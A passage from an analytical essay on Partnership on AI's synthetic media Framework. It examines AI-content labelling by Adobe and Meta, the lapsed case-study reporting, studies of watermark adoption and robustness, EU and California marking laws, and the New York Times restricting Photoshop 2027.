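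PAI put Adobe's case under disclosure rather than consent, which fits its definition of consent as permission from the people depicted. Leibowicz and Cardona discuss the "Do Not Train" tag, the part of the case that comes closest to consent from artists, but they treat it as a kind of content moderation. They also overstate Adobe's labelling. They describe a system with both signed metadata and invisible watermarking, and write that such protocols were already "baked into" Firefly, but Adobe had told PAI that the watermark was still to come.

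They also listed six possible changes to the Framework:

- recommending more than one method of disclosure
- calling for standardised disclosure that works across companies
- explaining how to label different kinds of creative work
- giving guidance on the likeness of people who are dead or missing
- giving guidance on consent from real people whose images appear in media
- defining what is "synthetic enough" to need a visible label.

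WITNESS had suggested four of these in its case study, all but the third and the last. PAI had described the case studies as a way to learn from practice, and it seems to have learned most from WITNESS, a supporter that doesn't build, create or distribute synthetic media.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

The last of the six changes soon became urgent. In spring 2024 Meta began labeling pictures on Facebook and Instagram "Made with AI". Metadata from editing software could trigger the label, and photographers who had only retouched real pictures complained when it appeared on their work. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Leibowicz told the Content Authenticity Initiative that the backlash came from people whose minor changes "didn't warrant that label", and that audiences want to know the difference between AI-edited and AI-generated content.

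TikTok and Bumble had asked Builders for more signals, but Meta had those signals and still misled people. The metadata could accurately record the use of an AI tool, but Meta turned it into a claim about the whole picture. Adobe had told PAI a few months earlier that it did not know how to label work made partly with AI, and Meta ran into the same problem with a very large audience. The new wording, "AI info", is accurate, but viewers learn less from it because it applies equally to a retouched portrait and an entirely invented scene.

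After the second round, PAI recommended separating material AI edits, which change what a picture means, from immaterial ones. PAI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* counts as material any photorealistic content, content about elections and current events, and changes that show people saying things they never said. Colour correction and noise reduction are typically immaterial. This would help with obvious cases, but "photorealistic content" could include nearly every photograph that Meta's users had complained about. PAI also undermines its own list with the example of a colour correction that changes a politician's skin. It therefore wants indirect disclosure on all media, whether or not AI was used, so that viewers can look up a picture's history and judge for themselves. Adobe had been promoting a similar approach since 2019, and PAI's has the same weakness, which is that it works only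 if the history reaches the viewer.

The later supporters disagreed about how far labels should go. Code for Africa wanted full disclosure of everything AI has generated or edited. Google's research made it wary of simple labels because they can lead people to assume that anything without one is authentic. The experience of Meta's photographers supports Google's view. Thorn and the Stanford researchers wrote about AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Labels do little against this material because the people who make it have no reason to disclose anything. PAI therefore asked companies to adopt safeguards when developing, releasing and hosting models.

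Code for Africa's example is weak evidence for labels. In May 2024 a South African opposition party broadcast an election advertisement with a computer-generated burning flag, and the president called it treasonous. PAI thinks a label could have reduced the backlash. Perhaps it could have, but many people were presumably angry that a party had shown the flag burning, whether or not the flames were real.

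Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), published in June, gives PAI's final recommendations from all 18 cases. One recommendation goes further than the Framework by advising organisations to seek consent "even for publicly available data, especially involving real people's likenesses". PAI marks it as relevant to Builders. The word "especially" means the advice could also cover data that shows nobody's face, such as an illustrator's drawings. But PAI took the idea from the Argentine portraits and doesn't mention artists or model training in that recommendation, so it would be a stretch to read it as a rule about how Adobe or Midjourney should obtain training data.

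### Whether PAI could enforce reporting

Leibowicz and Cardona raise the main objection to voluntary frameworks, which is that technology companies promote rules that serve their own interests to stave off government regulation. They agree that this "is often true", but reply that regulation was not keeping pace with synthetic media, that organisations wanted guidance, and that PAI could at least enforce a duty to report. WITNESS similarly acknowledged in its case study that flexible wording and a lack of enforcement might make the Framework look ineffectual, and it wanted PAI to keep stressing that the Framework is no substitute for legislation.

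PAI got a case study from every supporter. If PAI hadn't required them, the public would probably know less about why OpenAI distrusted metadata or how Bumble catches scammers. But the supporters had agreed to contribute a case study every year. By August 2026 the ten launch partners should have written about thirty. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* listed only ten, including one from Adobe. In late 2025, TikTok (2025) wrote that it had "shared public updates on how we live up to" the Framework, but PAI lists only one case study from TikTok.

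PAI seems to have let the yearly obligation lapse. On one web page, it still promises yearly reports but also describes the requirement as a single in-depth case study from each supporter. In its post about the last three cases, PAI said the collection was nearing its end "in its current format". The workload may be one reason, since Leibowicz and Cardona mention the "enormous effort and time" that the first cases took and suggest collecting shorter ones. PAI also promised in that post to work the lessons into the Framework "in the coming months". It published the June 2025 recommendations separately, and more than a year later it had not changed the wording of the practices.

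The cases that PAI did collect are weak evidence of compliance. Each organisation wrote its own and could choose the subject, and Leibowicz and Cardona say they had to push "emphatically" for more detail. The BBC and D-ID both chose projects from before the launch, so their cases can't show that the Framework changed anyone's behaviour. In the June 2025 summary, PAI nevertheless counted Bumble's better checks on dating profiles among the Framework's real-world effects, but Bumble had credited much of its progress to behavioural signals, which the Framework doesn't mention.

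Partners could choose their own subjects, which mattered for Adobe in particular. It wrote mainly about labels, where it had the most to report. Bloomberg's report on Midjourney images in Firefly's training data came out a month later, and in 2025 Adobe began offering other companies' models. A second yearly case study would have been an obvious place to explain both. PAI could have pressed for one, but PAI's rules would still have let Adobe write about something else.

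## Outside tests and the labelling laws of 2026

PAI did not check what Adobe wrote about Firefly, but anyone can download a Firefly image and inspect the file. In 2025 a group in the Netherlands did this for Firefly and 49 other image generators. In October 2026 a second group measured how well various watermarks, including Adobe's, survive ordinary handling. By then the European Union and California had passed laws requiring some form of marking.

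### Fifty image generators

For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) at Maastricht University tested 50 widely used systems. Ten, including Firefly, ChatGPT and Midjourney, run on their makers' own models and came from the top Google results for "AI image generation". Another thirty were apps and websites found through Google and Apple's App Store, most of which run on somebody else's model. The last ten were popular open-source systems on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

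The researchers made at least two images with each system at its standard settings. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other was for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's or, if the system refused, of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They then read each system's documentation and any available code, and searched the image files for metadata, C2PA records and two kinds of invisible watermark, neither of them Adobe's.

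They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. They call this adequate marking, which is generous because five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Twelve of the 19 used metadata, which is easy to remove. Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked images, compared with 11 of the other 40.

Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems put one on their images, but five of those let users avoid it by changing a setting or paying for a subscription. The other four systems, or 8% of the total, always labelled a deepfake.

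Firefly did better than almost all the others. It attached a C2PA record and was one of the four with a visible label. The label is odd, since Adobe says it doesn't add visible labels automatically. Adobe may have changed the product after the test. Or it may have labelled only images from free accounts, as some of the other companies did, since the researchers chose systems they could use for free. The test included only a couple of images from one model, Firefly Image 3, which isn't enough to show which explanation, if either, is right.

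The study predates the legal duty to mark AI content, and Rijsbosch and colleagues did not present it as a test of compliance. They examined files straight after saving them, so the 38% is the share of systems that apply a mark. Many of those marks would presumably disappear once people shared the images.

### How well the marks survive

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) measured how well openly available watermarks and fingerprints survive. The three work at Original Pictures Technologies. They tested four versions of TrustMark, Adobe's watermark, but left out Adobe's fingerprinting network because it has no public code. They added the watermarks to their own test images rather than using files from Firefly, so their results are about TrustMark in general. Adobe has not confirmed that ordinary Firefly images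 carry TrustMark.

Their first test put 85 images through 14 routine changes, such as compression, shrinking, blurring and cropping. After JPEG compression at a setting common on sharing sites, three of the four TrustMark versions returned the exact identifier for every image, and the fourth did so for 98%. Averaged over all 14 changes, the versions returned the exact identifier for between 79% and 86% of images.

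Cropping caused most of the failures. When a crop kept 70% of each side, or about half the picture, the software read only about 60% of the watermark's bits correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Someone who crops the fake flood picture to improve the composition could therefore destroy a TrustMark watermark by accident. Another open watermark, the Watermark Anything Model, kept 96% of its bits when only a quarter of the picture was left, though it carries 32 bits compared with TrustMark's 100.

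In the second, harder test, the researchers watermarked a set of product photographs with TrustMark and put them through 35 changes, including rotations, meme captions and screenshots. TrustMark gave the right identifier for 62% of the altered copies. DINOv2-S, an openly licensed model used for fingerprinting, recognised 61%. At least one of the two methods worked for 69%.

Adding a fingerprint helped less than one might hope, because the two methods often fail on the same copies. Neither worked on copies that had been heavily cropped, rotated by 15 degrees or more, or pasted into a screenshot template. A fingerprint designed for finding copies raised the combined figure to 78%, but its makers trained it on data licensed only for non-commercial use. Adobe's fingerprint could be better or worse than either of these fingerprints.

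These percentages don't predict how many Firefly images people could trace online. They give every change equal weight, but images uploaded in practice are probably compressed or resized far more often than they are rotated by 15 degrees. Both methods work well on compressed and resized images.

Depending on the version, TrustMark's detector also reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none, in at least one of the four forms the researchers tried. This happens because the error correction can turn random bits into a valid identifier. When the researchers checked the bits against the identifier they expected, they got no false matches.

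A social network checking an unknown picture does not know which identifier to expect, but it can look up any identifier it reads. The benchmark uses 61-bit identifiers, which allow about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ different values. If Adobe stored a billion records and misreadings were random, fewer than one misreading in a billion would match a real record. False alarms would then be harmless as long as the software showed only records it had found. They would do damage if a platform treated detecting a watermark as proof that AI made the picture, which would be a mistake anyway because Adobe also offers the watermark to photographers for signing their own work.

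Fingerprint searches produce more false matches as the collection grows. If the chance of a false match with any one stored image is *p*, a search of *N* images will produce *Np* false matches on average. With ten million images, *p* has to be about one in a billion to limit false matches to one per hundred searches. The benchmark was too small to measure rates that low, and Adobe's collection is presumably far larger than ten million.

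Like Adobe, Kazempourradi and colleagues tried a second check on each match. Theirs compared the geometry of the two pictures, but it didn't improve detection at the same rate of false matches. Many of the remaining errors involved near-copies, such as the same artwork on two phone cases. Near-copies are presumably common in Firefly too, because people rerun a prompt until they like the result.

### From a recommended practice to a duty

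In the Framework, PAI recommends that toolmakers make "best efforts" to embed signals in their output. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art.

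What is feasible is still open to dispute, but the company no longer makes the final decision. Rijsbosch and colleagues give the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The duty was due to start in August 2026. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August. Firefly has been available since 2023, so the later date probably applied to it.

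Adobe also cites the California AI Transparency Act. The company says that under the new laws, toolmakers must add "durable, machine-readable metadata" when people use generative AI to make or change qualifying content.

Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Watermarking* that policy may have to drive adoption because disclosure can discourage people from using a tool, giving its provider a commercial reason not to disclose. They point to reports that OpenAI decided against watermarking ChatGPT's output in 2024 partly because it might lose users. But of the 43 bills and laws that Fábrega and colleagues collected from the US and the EU, covering 2022 to the start of 2025, only seven had passed and 36 had failed.

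Their argument fits the 31 unmarked generators in the Maastricht study better than it fits Adobe, which was marking Firefly's images before any law required it. The main change for Adobe is that customers can no longer turn marking off. When somebody uses a qualifying generative tool in an Adobe app, the app automatically attaches C2PA metadata. The metadata can include the app, the AI model, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated the whole file or modified it. Adobe says this applies only to generative tools, not to "traditional AI-powered features".

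Metadata alone may not satisfy the EU's rule. Rijsbosch and colleagues doubt that it is robust enough, because it is so easy to remove. The Act's recitals list metadata, watermarks and fingerprints as acceptable techniques, which companies can combine. Adobe would have some difficulty arguing that a watermark isn't feasible, because it makes one, TrustMark, and gives away the code. But the Act sets no threshold, and Adobe could cite TrustMark's trouble with crops and false alarms as a reason not to rely on it.

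Visible labels are a separate duty. Under Article 50(4), whoever "deploys" a system that produces deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Rijsbosch and colleagues think a company running its own model in its own app is both provider and deployer, and they read the Act as requiring a label in the image itself. On that view, Adobe would have to label deepfakes that its customers make in Firefly. Adobe instead offers tools for adding a label and lets users decide whether to add one. This is defensible if the deployer is the advertising agency or newspaper that makes the image. Rijsbosch and colleagues' reading at least doesn't depend on thousands of customers knowing the law.

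The Act is clearer about other companies' models, placing the duty to mark on the provider of the app, not on the developer of the model inside it. The Maastricht researchers found that marks developers applied in their own products were often missing when another app used the same model. Adobe therefore can't leave it to Google to mark what people make with Google's models in Firefly.

### Photoshop 2027 and the New York Times

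In November 2026 the New York Times emailed its freelance photographers, telling them not to use Photoshop 2027, which Adobe had released that month, on assignments for the paper. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, the email came from Meaghan Looram, the director of photography, and Josh Haner, one of her deputies. A Times spokesperson confirmed it to The Verge and PetaPixel. The restriction covers version 28.0.0 and all later updates, at least for now.

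The editors explained that some functions in the new version use generative AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can leave metadata "identifying photographs as AI-generated". In May the Times had reminded contributors that they must not submit anything "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI tools, as Harrison Dupré reported in Futurism. The metadata could make a freelancer who had only meant to tidy up a picture appear to have broken that rule.

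Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes The Verge's report at length. The Verge called the metadata "a blunt way of describing what happened in post-production" and said it could make a newspaper lose its readers' trust. It also said that people can't always tell which of Adobe's tools use AI, and that even older ones, such as automated selection, may now count as AI.

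The names of the tools don't always help. Adobe's (2026) list of new features includes "Generative restyle", which a careful photographer would know to avoid, and "Relight", which adds up to three light sources to a picture. She can't tell from the name "Relight" whether the tool will leave a tag.

Photographers can consult lists of Photoshop tools that don't add Content Credentials, but these lists go out of date. *AI Tool Guidelines* (September 2025), from the Canadian photography association CAPA, sorted the tools by whether they added credentials. Colour and brightness adjustments, ordinary cropping, noise reduction, the Clone Stamp and the Spot Healing Brush did not, while Generative Fill, Generative Upscale and Generative Expand did. But Generative Expand works through the Crop tool, and the Remove tool added credentials unless generative AI was switched off, so a photographer could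 use the same tool on two pictures and get credentials on only one. Adobe has since upgraded the Remove tool to also remove an object's shadow and reflection.

One second-hand report describes a test of the new version. Barlark's *Adobe Added So Much AI* (2026), an article written by an AI model, says the website DIY Photography confirmed that basic blemish retouching in Photoshop 2027 triggers the tag. Even if this is right, the result depends on the tool and settings the tester used.

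Tagging a photograph for a removed blemish would also be less unfair at the Times than elsewhere, because the paper says that it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" photographs and allows only minimal colour adjustments. A freelancer who used generative AI to remove a spot would have broken those rules, and the tag would have revealed the edit. The Times has a much stronger complaint if colour correction or automated selection can trigger the tag. The Verge's remark about selection tools suggests that this might happen, but Adobe's statement that traditional AI features are exempt suggests that it shouldn't. Neither the blemish test nor CAPA's older list establishes whether it happens in the new version.

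Avoiding Photoshop 2027 may not solve the problem either. Adobe began adding the metadata across its apps in August, before this version came out. The Chinese news digest *Photoshop 2027 的 AI 標記與紐約時報給接案攝影師的限制* (2026) points out that the generative tools in Photoshop 2026 may therefore leave the same tag. A ban on particular tools would be more precise, but the editors would need to know which tools to ban, and they complain that users can't tell.

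Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions when the story appeared on 24 November, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). It had responded to a similar complaint about Lightroom, its other photo editor, from a user who reported that pictures edited with Generative Remove still had an AI tag after turning off Content Credentials. A moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was by design and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for small blemishes. Adobe's FAQ advises people who see an unexpected label on a social network to contact that network.

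In 2024 Adobe told PAI that it didn't know how to label work made only partly with AI. The distinction between "generated" and "modified" partly solves this problem, since "modified" would accurately describe a news photograph with one spot removed. But the Times's editors were worried about metadata that identifies photographs as AI-generated, and a platform could easily label "modified" photographs that way, much as Meta did with its "Made with AI" label.

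Photoshop can record whether someone used AI, and if photographers turn on the optional Content Credentials, it also adds a history of the edits to the file. A picture editor could use this to check what the AI tool had done, which would help the Times decide whether to publish a photograph, even if readers on social networks never saw the history.
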